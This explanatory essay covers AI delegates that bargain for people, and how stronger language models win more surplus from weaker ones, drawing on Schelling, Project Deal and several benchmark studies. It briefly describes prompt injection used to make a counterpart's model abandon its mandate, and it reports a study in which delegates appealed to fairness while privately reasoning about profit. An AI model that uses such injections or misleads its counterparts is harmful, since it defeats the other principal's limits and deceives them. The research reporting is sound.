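# When AI negotiators are unequal: how stronger models exploit weaker ones, and what that does to commitment through a delegate

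## Delegates, mandates and three ways to lose a negotiation

AI negotiation is bargaining in which a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, makes and answers offers on someone's behalf. Firms already use it for routine purchasing. Walmart, for example, uses software from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026). People may also come to use it for private sales. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial in which Claude models traded employees' belongings, the same lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when a stronger model was the seller and $35 when a weaker one was.

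The side with the weaker model may get a worse price. Less obviously, it may also be unable to keep its promises. If a seller announces that its model will not go below some figure, the buyer's stronger model may still be able to get it to go lower.

The *principal* is the person, firm or state with money at stake. The *delegate* is the model that bargains for the principal, together with its prompt and tools, and the delegate on the other side is its *counterpart*. The *mandate* is the set of instructions and limits the principal gives the delegate. In most experiments it is a few lines of English. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave each buying delegate a budget and told it to get the lowest price it could, to reject anything over budget, and to reveal the budget only if it had to. The software did not stop the delegate from agreeing to a price over its budget.

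### One sale

Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and the seller's cost is 60. These are their *reservation prices*, the worst price each side would accept. Any price in between leaves both better off. The *surplus*, the total gain from trading, is 100 − 60 = 40, and the price only determines how they split it. At a price p the seller gains p − 60, so the seller's *surplus share* is (p − 60)/40. A price of 80 splits the surplus evenly, and a price of 90 gives the seller three quarters of it. Each increase of 1 in the price adds 2.5 percentage points to the seller's share.

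A limit in a mandate need not equal the reservation price. The seller would rather sell at 61 than keep the item, but can still tell the delegate to refuse anything under 90.

### Why a mandate can be worth money

These numbers give no reason to settle on 80 rather than any other price between 60 and 100. Schelling (1960) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that whatever price two well-informed bargainers settle on, at least one of them would have accepted a worse price rather than lose the deal, and the other knows this. He therefore looked at moves by which a bargainer gives up the freedom to concede.

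Suppose the seller's delegate cannot go below 90 and the buyer knows it. The buyer can pay 90 and gain 10, or walk away with nothing. A buyer who cares only about money will pay, so the seller gets 30 of the 40 without having to be persuasive. In Schelling's own example, a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer's purchasing agent has authority from a board of directors to pay $16,000 "but not a cent more", and the board cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows all this and has not already made a similar commitment, the house sells for $16,000.

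This works only if the instructions are hard to change, the other side can see that they are, and the other side has no way around the delegate. If a floor of 90 is secret, holding to it looks like stubborn haggling. Schelling's example of the last problem is a buyer who bets a third party that he will not pay more than a certain price. The seller can go to the third party and negotiate a release. With an AI delegate, the other side would naturally approach the principal, who can usually rewrite a prompt in a minute. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that such commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives principals a reason to hand over more control than they otherwise would.

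Schelling also denied that skill is always an advantage in bargaining, since a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. If a simple-minded delegate is obstinate, it may make the best commitment, because clever arguments for conceding will not sway it. But a weak language model may well be pliable instead.

Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* quotes the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten crediting Schelling with first pointing out the importance of being able to make firm commitments. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) formally models delegation as a strategic choice. The owners of rival firms write pay contracts for their managers, who then compete. When firms compete on quantity, each owner pays the manager more for an extra unit of output than the unit adds to the firm's profit.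 This makes the manager overproduce, which would reduce profit if the rival did not respond, but it benefits the owner because the rival expects the extra output and cuts back. When firms sell differentiated goods and compete on price, owners instead pay managers less than the marginal profit, which makes them compete less aggressively. A principal can therefore gain by giving a delegate aims that differ from the principal's own, but the toughest aims are not always the best.

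Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, carry this over to AI. A principal often wants a delegate who is less desperate for a deal than the principal is. Human delegates arrive with preferences of their own, whereas a principal could in theory choose an AI delegate's preferences quite freely. They see a danger in that freedom, a "race to the bottom" that destroys surplus, and the 100/60 sale shows how it could happen:

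| | Buyer's delegate is flexible | Buyer's delegate cannot go above 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's delegate is flexible** | Price 80: each side gains 20 | Price 70: seller gains 10, buyer 30 |
| **Seller's delegate cannot go below 90** | Price 90: seller gains 30, buyer 10 | No sale: neither side gains anything |

Each principal would like to be the only one with a rigid delegate. If both manage it, the whole 40 is lost.

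All of this assumes that the delegate does as it is told. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* observes that economists have mostly studied disobedient delegates separately from commitment through delegation, and it tries to combine the two in a model of a seller, her intermediary and a buyer. The two have to be studied together for AI delegates, because a price floor of 90 isn't credible to buyers if the model sometimes sells at 82.

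### Out-bargained, talked round, or simply wrong

Give the seller a weaker model than the buyer's. There are three quite different ways in which this can cost the seller money.

The buyer's delegate may out-bargain the seller's weaker delegate, sometimes with little effort, even if the latter stays within its mandate. Told to accept anything above 60 and get the best price it can, the weaker delegate opens low, concedes quickly and sells at 68. It has obeyed every limit, but the seller is 12 worse off than with an even split. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in buying delegates with generous budgets, which tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget, although their instructions were to get the lowest price possible. Averaged over all models, the discount from the retail price was nearly nine percentage points larger at the budget level with the best results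 than at the one with the worst.

The counterpart may also talk or trick the delegate out of its mandate. If the seller's floor is 90, the buyer's delegate might argue that the figure was meant to include delivery, or that the seller would surely prefer 82 to no sale. Schelling called the human version casuistry, and wrote that you may undo an opponent's commitment by showing him that he is not really committed or has miscalculated his commitment. Language models add a cruder method, prompt injection, in which one side hides text in a message so that the other side's model will treat it as a new instruction. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes misrepresenting one's own position from finding a flaw in the counterpart and building a strategy around it. It argues that unequal capability helps most with the second, because the stronger model is better placed to spot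 the flaw. The exposure of current models is less clear. A safety test in *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found that they resist obvious attempts to exploit a contract, but the paper leaves prompt injection and attacks that adapt to the target for later work.

Finally, the delegate may break its mandate through its own error. Liang and Xu had models negotiate a quantity and a payment for a supply contract, and told them to reject any deal that would lose money. One side still ended up with a loss in 19.2% of negotiations among the weakest of the three grades of model they tested, compared with 0.6% for the middle grade and none for the best. In four fifths of the cases they examined, a buyer had agreed to pay more than the goods could be expected to bring in.

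How well a delegate keeps to a limit seems to depend a good deal on the kind of limit. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini did worst in that study, making a loss in 36.2% of its negotiations. Yet in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues it exceeded its budget in only 0.36% of cases, the best result of nine models, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.76%. This is probably because keeping to a budget means comparing two numbers, whereas avoiding a loss on the supply contract meant working out expected sales under uncertain demand. A principal with a weak delegate would do well to state limits as plain figures.

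A delegate that is out-bargained can still make a credible commitment. If it sells at 68 when its floor is 60, it has bargained poorly but kept to its floor, so a buyer who hears that the floor is now 90 has no reason to doubt it. Persuasion and error weaken the commitment because they can lead the delegate to sell below its floor. Once buyers learn that this sometimes happens, it makes sense for them to refuse 90 at first, because a buyer who can argue for a while and still buy at 90 if the argument fails loses nothing by trying. The seller then loses part of the premium even in sales where the delegate would have kept to its floor.

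It is hard to tell persuasion from error just by counting broken limits. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini never sold below cost at four of the five budget levels, but it occasionally did at the lowest, where the buyer's budget was less than the seller's cost. Those sales could have been the result of error or persuasion. Testing the same delegate against different counterparts would show which, because a pure error should occur at the same rate against all of them, while a mandate with only *relative robustness* holds less often as the counterpart becomes more persuasive.

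### The swap test

"Exploitation" suggests a villain, but it can be defined without one. Keep the item, the values, the roles, the mandates and the counterpart as they are, and replace only one delegate's model with a weaker one. The exploitation is the counterpart's extra gain:

extra gain = counterpart's gain against the weaker model − counterpart's gain against the stronger model

If two strong delegates settle at 80, and the price drops to 74 when the seller switches to a weaker model, the buyer's gain rises from 20 to 26. The weaker model costs the seller 6, or 15% of the surplus.

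Liang and Xu tested this with real models. They first had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 negotiate against itself (*self-play*), and the buyer took 37.9% of the surplus. When the smaller GPT-5-mini was the seller instead, the GPT-5.2 buyer took 52.3%. The difference of 14.4 percentage points would be worth a little under 6 to the buyer in the 100/60 sale.

In this test, the counterpart's gain equals the principal's loss only if the two sides close the same deals either way. If a weaker delegate always sells at 80 but fails to close one sale in five, the seller's and the buyer's average gains both fall from 20 to 16, so the principal loses 4 without being exploited. Zhu and colleagues handled this by comparing only the 39 negotiations that every pairing of models had completed. This isolates the effect on price but ignores sales that a weak model failed to make. The counterpart's extra gain can also be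 negative if the weaker model has a tougher *bargaining profile*, meaning its habits in opening, conceding and accepting.

An extra gain doesn't imply that anyone lied, either. Schelling distinguished deceiving people about facts from the tactic of convincing them that you won't budge, which is possible even when each side knows everything about the other. Much of what the stronger models do looks tactical, or just patient. When Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini, negotiations lasted an average of 2.46 rounds when the stronger model was selling and 2.03 when the weaker one was. They attribute the stronger seller's higher profit to this willingness to hold out.

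Better evidence that a weak model can do badly without being deceived comes from *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating models. In one run, the counterpart made offers without any accompanying language. The three models in that run, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20 and GPT-4o-mini, ranked in the same order as when the counterpart could talk, and the gaps between them were larger than the effect of removing the language on any one model. The two stronger models got better terms from the silent counterpart. This does not show that models bargain honestly when they can talk. Liang and Xu found delegates appealing to fairness in their messages while their private reasoning was about their own profit.

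### Measuring the capability gap

The swap test needs an independent way to tell which model is weaker. Researchers measure the *capability gap*, the difference in general ability between two delegates, in three main ways.

The simplest is the developer's own product range. Liang and Xu sort nine models into flagship, mid-tier and baseline, which for OpenAI means GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini. Tiers are easy to read, but they combine several differences between models. All three baseline models belong to an earlier generation, and two of them, unlike the other seven models, do not reason step by step before answering. Those two account for nearly all the loss-making deals.

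Parameter count, the number of adjustable weights in a model, is a cleaner measure. Zhu and colleagues compared six versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, so size varied within a single model family. Parameter count is not much help in comparing models from different developers, who use different training methods and often keep the counts of their commercial models secret.

The measure that works across developers is a rating of the Elo type, named after the inventor of the chess system. The best-known source is Chatbot Arena, a website where, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". A statistical procedure called the Bradley-Terry model, which LMArena's *Arena-Rank* software applies to the votes,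 then finds the set of ratings that best fits all the results. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

with a tie counting as half a win. Equal ratings give 50%. *The Token Games* (2026), which uses the same formula to rate models that set each other puzzles, puts a lead of 100 points at about 64% and a lead of 400 at about 91%. For a sense of scale, Chen and colleagues estimate that the average model on Chatbot Arena in August 2024 would score about 78% against the average model of May 2023, which corresponds to roughly 220 points.

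A 64% expected score means that people would prefer the higher-rated model's answers in about 64 comparisons out of 100, not that the model would win 64% of the surplus in a negotiation. People compared answers to whatever they happened to ask, and few asked the models to negotiate. The formula also gives each model a single rating, so model A's lead over B and B's lead over C determine A's expected score against C, a pattern that may not hold in bargaining.

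## How much more a stronger model gets

The most lifelike test of unequal delegates was Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Anthropic recruited 69 employees with things to sell and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what style. Their answers became the delegates' mandates. The delegates then traded over Slack, posting listings and haggling in ordinary English, and their principals could not step in. At the end, people met and exchanged the goods, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

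Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel, with the same people, goods and mandates. In two runs, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was the real one, and its delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which run was real and how the runs differed only after answering a survey. This design is close to the swap test, but the rest of the market also changes between runs, so a seller's delegate may deal with different buyers in each.

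### What the better model was worth

Anthropic compared the price of each item across the runs, using all 782 sales. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was $20.05, so these are differences of about 13% and 12%. If the model made no difference, gaps at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time for sellers and 1.5% for buyers. These p-values are both under 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a simpler comparison of 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average.

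The biggest gaps on single items were much larger. Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. In the Opus sale, the seller's delegate suggested $75, the buyer's delegate offered $55, and they split the difference. The buyer's delegate had already announced in its advertisement that it had up to $100 to spend. For the lab-grown ruby, $20 of the $30 gap between the final prices was already there in the asking prices. Opus asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and then came down. These two anecdotes suggest that a weak delegate can lose money just by misjudging what something is worth, whoever is on the other side, but they can't establish how often this happens.

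The $2.45 from the item-by-item comparison is a better estimate of what a buyer loses by using Haiku than the difference between Anthropic's average prices. The average was $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both sides used Opus. That $5.55 difference probably overstates the advantage, because each average covers whatever goods were sold in that kind of pairing, and the two sets of goods may not have been equally valuable.

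Opus users also completed about two more deals each (2.07, p = 0.001), which is a lot given that the average participant in the real run took part in between five and six. Most of the extra deals seem to have been purchases. An item was about 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell with an Opus seller (p = 0.057, just short of statistical significance), which comes to only about half an extra sale per person at around eight listings each. Extra purchases help the principal only if the principal wants the items, and in the real run an Opus delegate bought one employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

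Anthropic points out that trading partners were not randomly assigned, so the estimates may overstate Opus's effect on price if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. A principal has little reason to care whether the extra $2.68 came from tougher haggling or from finding a keener buyer. The distinction matters more for judging exploitation, because finding a keener buyer takes nothing from a weaker delegate.

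The participants were also volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the models, and they were trading with colleagues and spending their employer's money. One asked his delegate to make sure people thought of him as nice. Anthropic did not try to make the market especially competitive, and the gap might well be wider between firms with strong reasons to use any advantage they have.

### Why the losers did not notice

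After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus delegates averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku delegates 4.06, both almost exactly at the midpoint of 4. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.378).

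Participants saw the results of all four runs before they answered, which is more information than ordinary customers would have. Someone who sells a bicycle through an app sees one price and never finds out what a better model would have got, so they have little reason to complain or change models.

Still, the survey doesn't quite establish that people "did not notice". In the most direct test, a ranking, 17 of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other preferred the results of their Opus run, while 11 preferred those of their Haiku run. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. A split of 17 to 11 could occur if nobody could tell the difference, but also if a fair number of people could. The average fairness ratings may also hide unfairness that participants noticed. If the two ends of the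 scale stood for the buyer and the seller, the ratings of a Haiku user who sold too cheaply and another who paid too much would cancel each other out.

The sums were small, too. A Haiku user was worse off by around $2.50 a deal, or perhaps $13 over five or so deals, on second-hand goods that nobody could value to the dollar. People might look more carefully at what a delegate paid for a car, but they would still need something to compare it with.

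### Whether instructions can make up the difference

Telling a delegate to bargain harder, an obvious and easy remedy for a weak model, had no detectable effect in Project Deal. Some participants asked for friendliness, and others told their delegates to open with very low offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out the aggressive ones. Aggressive sellers got roughly $6 more for what they sold, but almost all of this came from their asking prices, which averaged about $26 higher. Adjusting for asking price cut the advantage to about $1, which was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less, and aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell.

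The delegates followed people's instructions about style. One employee asked for the manner of "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and his delegate role-played leaning on fence posts and gazing into sunsets while selling a toy dog.

The effects of model and instructions are hard to compare fairly because Anthropic assigned the models at random, while participants chose their own instructions. People who ask for hard bargaining may differ from their colleagues in other ways, including in what they own. Anthropic also notes that its result is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that the way people prompt their delegates affects performance.

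Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, addresses part of this problem. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about their reading tastes. Their delegates then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor to get everyone a summer read they would enjoy. Afterwards, Anthropic reran each trading floor dozens of times, varying the models and instructions. The choice of model again affected how well a delegate negotiated more than the choice of instructions did.

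The sequel also shows that any model is limited by what it knows about its principal. Each participant ranked ten books, and Anthropic checked how well the delegate's ranking matched. The delegate put 61% of the 45 possible pairs in the right order, or about 27, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. That is surprisingly good for such a short conversation, as Anthropic notes, but the delegate still got nearly two pairs in five wrong. The market fell short mostly because delegates lacked information about their principals, and much less because of how they traded. A principal who has said almost nothing about what they want would probably gain more from talking for another five minutes than from having a tougher negotiator.

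Mandates may still matter, because the instructions that failed in Project Deal were about tone, and numbers seem to have more influence. The aggressive sellers got higher prices, but they had also asked for more, perhaps partly because their goods were more valuable. In the shopping experiments of Zhu and colleagues, changing the buyer's budget moved the average discount about as much as many changes of model did. Giving a delegate a lower budget may therefore help even if telling it to be tough does not.

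### How the loss grows with the gap

Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 come from the same company and generation, but Zhu and colleagues tested models with much wider gaps between them. They had each of nine models negotiate against every model, including itself, as both buyer and seller. Each of the 81 pairings negotiated 250 times, over 50 products from a collection of electronics, vehicles and homes, with five different buyer budgets for each product. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer went first, and the two had up to 30 rounds to agree. Another model, GPT-4o, read each exchange to work out the current price and whether they had a deal.

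All nine models are now old. The newest date from spring 2025, and the weakest, GPT-3.5, belongs to the first months of ChatGPT. Nobody would choose these models today, so the pattern is more useful than the levels. The clearest results come from the 39 negotiations that every selected pairing completed, with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the strong model:

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from retail price | Average payment, compared with R1 against R1 |
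|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | (baseline) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | 6.94% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | 7.62% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | 14.13% lower |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | 1.10% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | 2.09% higher |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | 2.09% higher |

The average payment was around $1.4 million, so homes dominate the last column. The discount column is a better guide to ordinary shopping because it weights a laptop and a house equally. In both columns, the side with the weaker model does worse, and the larger Qwen model does better than the smaller one.

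The last column measures how much less revenue the seller gets, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as how much less the seller "earns". Profit falls much faster than revenue. Suppose a product retails at 100 and costs the seller 80. A discount of 6.11% leaves a profit of 13.89, while a discount of 17.35% leaves 2.65, so the seller loses four fifths of the profit by using GPT-3.5. In the full set of negotiations, most of the other models made roughly ten times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much.

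Sellers lost far more from a weak model than buyers did. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when the seller was GPT-3.5, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when the buyer was GPT-3.5. The retail price probably explains much of this. A strong seller gave even a strong buyer only 6% off, so a weak buyer had 6 points to lose before paying full price. A weak seller could drop its price from retail to wholesale cost or lower. In Project Deal, where second-hand goods had no listed price, buyers and sellers lost about the same amount from having the weaker model, so it would be a mistake to tell buyers in general that a weak model is good enough.

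When the budget was above the retail price, the buyer's delegate sometimes paid more than the retail price. In many of the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller asked early on how much the buyer could spend, the buyer's delegate revealed the budget despite its instructions, and the seller then used that figure as the starting point. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and the two Qwen models overpaid, while the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini did not.

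The six sizes of Qwen2.5 give a cleaner comparison. Zhu and colleagues had them negotiate with one another and with DeepSeek-R1. In both tests, the larger versions tended to get bigger discounts as buyers and give away less as sellers. This is good evidence that the advantage comes from capability, and not only from differences in the habits that each company trains into its models.

Larger models were also better at staying within their limits, though less consistently. As sellers, Qwen2.5-7B agreed to prices below cost in 7.91% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 5.75%, compared with 2.14% for Qwen2.5-14B and less than that for the other six. As buyers, however, o3 and o4-mini went over budget in nearly 3% of cases, several times as often as GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker bargainer. A principal therefore can't assume that the delegate that gets the best prices is also the most likely to stay within its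 limits.

Since then, researchers have tested many more models. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that some frontier models consistently dominate and exploit weaker counterparts across several games. The largest study is *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), by Zhang, Chen and colleagues. They measured the capability of more than 30 models by their LMArena Elo ratings and ran more than 5,000 games of three kinds: item allocation, where the delegates divide a set of goods; treaty bargaining, where they settle the terms of an agreement; and participatory budgeting, where they decide which shared projects to fund. The more capable the stronger delegate was, the more it extracted from weaker ones.

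"Extracts" needs a standard of fairness, because a delegate that gets more than half has not necessarily taken advantage of anyone. A Princeton senior thesis of the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), uses two standards. For items and accords it uses the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. In the 100/60 sale, that means choosing the price p that maximizes

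(p − 60) × (100 − p)

At a price of 80 the product is 20 × 20 = 400, and at 90 it is 30 × 10 = 300. The fair price is therefore 80, and a seller who gets 90 has taken 10 more than a fair share. The rule is more useful when the two sides value things differently. Suppose a tent is worth 8 to the first side and 4 to the second, and a bicycle is worth 2 to the first and 6 to the second. If the first side gets the tent and the second gets the bicycle, the product is 8 × 6 = 48. If they swap, it is 2 × 4 = 8, and if one side gets both, it is 0.

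The standard for participatory budgeting is Lindahl cost sharing, in which each side pays in proportion to how much it benefits. If a project costs 60 and is worth 60 to the first side and 40 to the second, they would pay 36 and 24. If the first side's stronger delegate persuades the second side to pay 35, it has exploited that side by 11, even though both sides still gain from the project.

Zhang and colleagues place the crossover from fair to exploitative play among today's best models. If they are right, the problem isn't limited to obsolete models such as GPT-3.5, and a principal may be on the losing side even with a model that is good at everything else.

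The type of game also matters, although the details are unsettled. Zhang and colleagues found that treaty bargaining remained more stable under capability gaps than the other two games. But the thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and diplomatic accords, so it is too early to tell a weak party that it is safe in treaty talks. In budgeting, scarce funds made it hard for delegates to coordinate. The thesis's preliminary results for games with more than two delegates suggest that more capable delegates can keep their advantage and sometimes increase it, because they benefit from coalitions and obvious points of agreement.

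A principal with a weak model probably can't catch up with a stronger opponent just by paying for more reasoning. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a model could use for reasoning, and found that a larger allowance did not reliably improve its bargaining. Liang and Xu found that more reasoning effort shortened negotiations but left the buyer's share statistically unchanged.

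### A larger total and a larger share

These studies measure different things, and a percentage of the price is not a percentage of the surplus. For a crude comparison, take the 100/60 sale at the even price of 80 and apply the price effects to it:

| Test | Side with the weaker model | Effect on the price | Surplus lost in the 100/60 sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Project Deal | Seller | 13% lower | 27% |
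| Anthropic, Project Deal | Buyer | 12% higher | 24% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Seller | 7% to 14% lower | 14% to 28% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Buyer | 1% to 2% higher | 2% to 4% |
| Liang and Xu, GPT-5-mini for GPT-5.2 | Seller | (share measured directly) | 14% |

The last column depends heavily on the assumption that the surplus is half the price. The same change in price would take a larger share of the surplus from a car dealer with a thin margin, and a smaller share from someone clearing out a closet who would almost have given the item away. Still, the results for sellers are similar, between a seventh and a bit over a quarter of the surplus, even though the gap between GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 is much wider than the one between Haiku and Opus. The bargaining situation, especially whether there is a known retail price, seems to matter about as much as the size of the gap between the models.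 Project Swap is only loosely comparable, since it mainly compares changing the model with changing the instructions.

These figures describe how the two sides divide a deal, but stronger models can also increase the total. Zhang and colleagues found that joint efficiency rose with capability, along with extraction. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest tier of models achieved 91.0% of the possible surplus, the middle tier 96.4% and the best tier 98.9%. A party can therefore get a smaller share against a stronger counterpart and still gain more than it would against a weaker one.

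Suppose two weak delegates always agree on 80 but fail to close one sale in five. Each side gains 16 on average, and the total is 32 out of a possible 40. Now the buyer switches to a stronger model that closes every sale. The total rises to 40. If the new price is 78, the seller gains 18 and is better off than before, despite getting less than half. If the new price is 72, the seller gains only 12, and the buyer has taken all of the extra surplus and some of the seller's old gain as well. The seller breaks even at 76. More generally,

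weaker side's gain = total surplus achieved × weaker side's share

so the weaker side loses whenever its share falls by a larger proportion than the total rises. This is what Zhang and colleagues mean when they warn that choosing a more capable model does not guarantee a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

On the available numbers, the loss of share usually outweighs the gain in the total. In Liang and Xu's study, moving from the weakest to the best tier raises the total by about 9%, so a side that had half of the surplus would break even if its share fell to 46%. But swapping GPT-5-mini for GPT-5.2 in the same study, a smaller step in capability, moved the share by 14.4 percentage points. The two figures come from different comparisons, but the difference is large enough that the bigger total would make up for the lost share only in very unusual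 circumstances.

In Project Deal, Opus users made about two more deals each than Haiku users in the mixed markets, but some of those extra deals may have been ones that Haiku users would otherwise have made. If Opus had created that much extra trade, all-Opus markets should have had more deals than mixed ones. The real run, which was all Opus, had 186 deals, while the other three runs averaged 199. This is weak evidence, since only two of those three runs were mixed and the third was also all Opus.

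In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a high deal rate could be a bad sign. GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B closed more deals than average at every budget level, including the one where the buyer could not afford the seller's cost, so any deal broke at least one side's mandate. Closing too few deals was also common. The reasoning model o3 had the strongest record on price as both buyer and seller, but it closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. When there was a surplus to share, each missed sale cost both principals money.

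The balance between a larger total surplus and a smaller share of it may get worse for the weaker side as models improve. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, the best models achieve 98.9% of the possible surplus, so the total can hardly grow, but its division can still change a lot. If one side's model improved further, that side's gain would come almost entirely from the other side's share. The total has more room to grow in markets like the one for books, where the delegates missed some of the possible surplus because they did not know their principals well enough.

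## Why the more capable model does not always win

Most comparisons so far pit models from one company against each other, or recent models against very old ones, and the stronger model usually gets the better deal. This pattern is much less reliable when two companies' best models negotiate with each other. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They found that capability is a good predictor of how much surplus a pair of delegates creates, but not of who gets it.

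### A negotiation with a known solution

In their game, a seller can make a product for 30 a unit and a buyer can resell it for 60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't agree. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). The payment divides the surplus, as the price does in the 100/60 sale, but the quantity determines how much surplus there is. If the buyer orders 60 units when customers want 80, the two have less surplus to share.

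Delay also reduces each delegate's profit. Each has a discount factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies its profit once for every round of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a profit of 100 is worth 90 if agreement comes one round later and 81 if it comes two rounds later. Each delegate's prompt includes both discount factors.

Economists have worked out how perfectly rational bargainers would play this game. They would agree after 1.25 rounds on average, whereas the models took 2.98. The models' final contracts captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before accounting for delay, but after accounting for it, the models lost about a third of that surplus. The flagship models took longer than the weakest tier (3.25 rounds against 2.75) and used the extra time to find better contracts.

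The loss-making deals also depended on capability, with the weakest models typically getting the arithmetic wrong while sounding confident. One buyer facing low demand offered 2,400 for 40 units and wrote in its private reasoning that this would leave a small profit. The buyer would take in 2,400 only if it sold every unit at 60, so it could at best break even. Allowing for unsold stock, its expected revenue was about 2,161. A simple check outside the model would have caught the error.

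### The best buyer and the worst seller

Between two OpenAI models, the stronger one won. GPT-5.2 took 52.3% of the surplus when it bought from GPT-5-mini. When they switched roles, GPT-5-mini took 35.2% as the buyer, leaving 64.8% for GPT-5.2. Averaged over the two roles, GPT-5.2 took about 58.6%.

Liang and Xu also paired the three companies' flagships with one another, in both directions. Together with their self-play results, this gives the buyer's share for every combination:

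| Seller's model | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Each row is a swap test for the buyer, and each column is a swap test for the seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got the most as a buyer, whoever was selling, but was by far the worst seller, whoever was buying. No single capability rating can explain this, because it would have to rank the same model both first and last.

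When selling to GPT-5.2, the mid-tier GPT-5-mini kept 47.7% of the surplus, while the flagship Qwen3-Max kept only 33.6%. In the 100/60 sale, a seller who picked Qwen3-Max because it ranks higher in its company's range would have earned nearly 6 less than with GPT-5-mini.

Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest of the three against other companies' models, since it took 66.7% on average as a buyer, while Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as a seller. Gemini's average overstates its strength as a buyer because half of its purchases were from Qwen, the softest seller, whereas Qwen's average as a buyer excludes that opponent. Gemini's advantage is that it is weak in neither role. Averaged over buying and selling, it took about 56% against GPT-5.2 and 59% against Qwen. Its lead over Qwen is about the same size as GPT-5.2's lead over GPT-5-mini, so the choice between flagships can matter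 as much as a step down in tier.

Self-play hides most of this. When Qwen negotiates with itself, the buyer's share is 91.4%, which could mean that Qwen is a very strong buyer or a very weak seller. Only matches against other models can show that it is to some extent both. When Gemini negotiates with itself, the buyer's share is an unremarkable 53.9% because both sides bargain aggressively and the effects cancel out.

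Liang and Xu call a bargaining advantage *relational*, meaning that the share a model gets depends on its role and its counterpart, so its self-play result does not carry over to every negotiation. The word may be too strong for their results, however. The three buyers finish in the same order against every seller, with fairly similar gaps between them. With only three models it is hard to be sure, but each seems to have one level of skill as a buyer and another as a seller, whoever the opponent is. If so, a principal could learn a lot by testing a delegate in its intended role against a few different counterparts.

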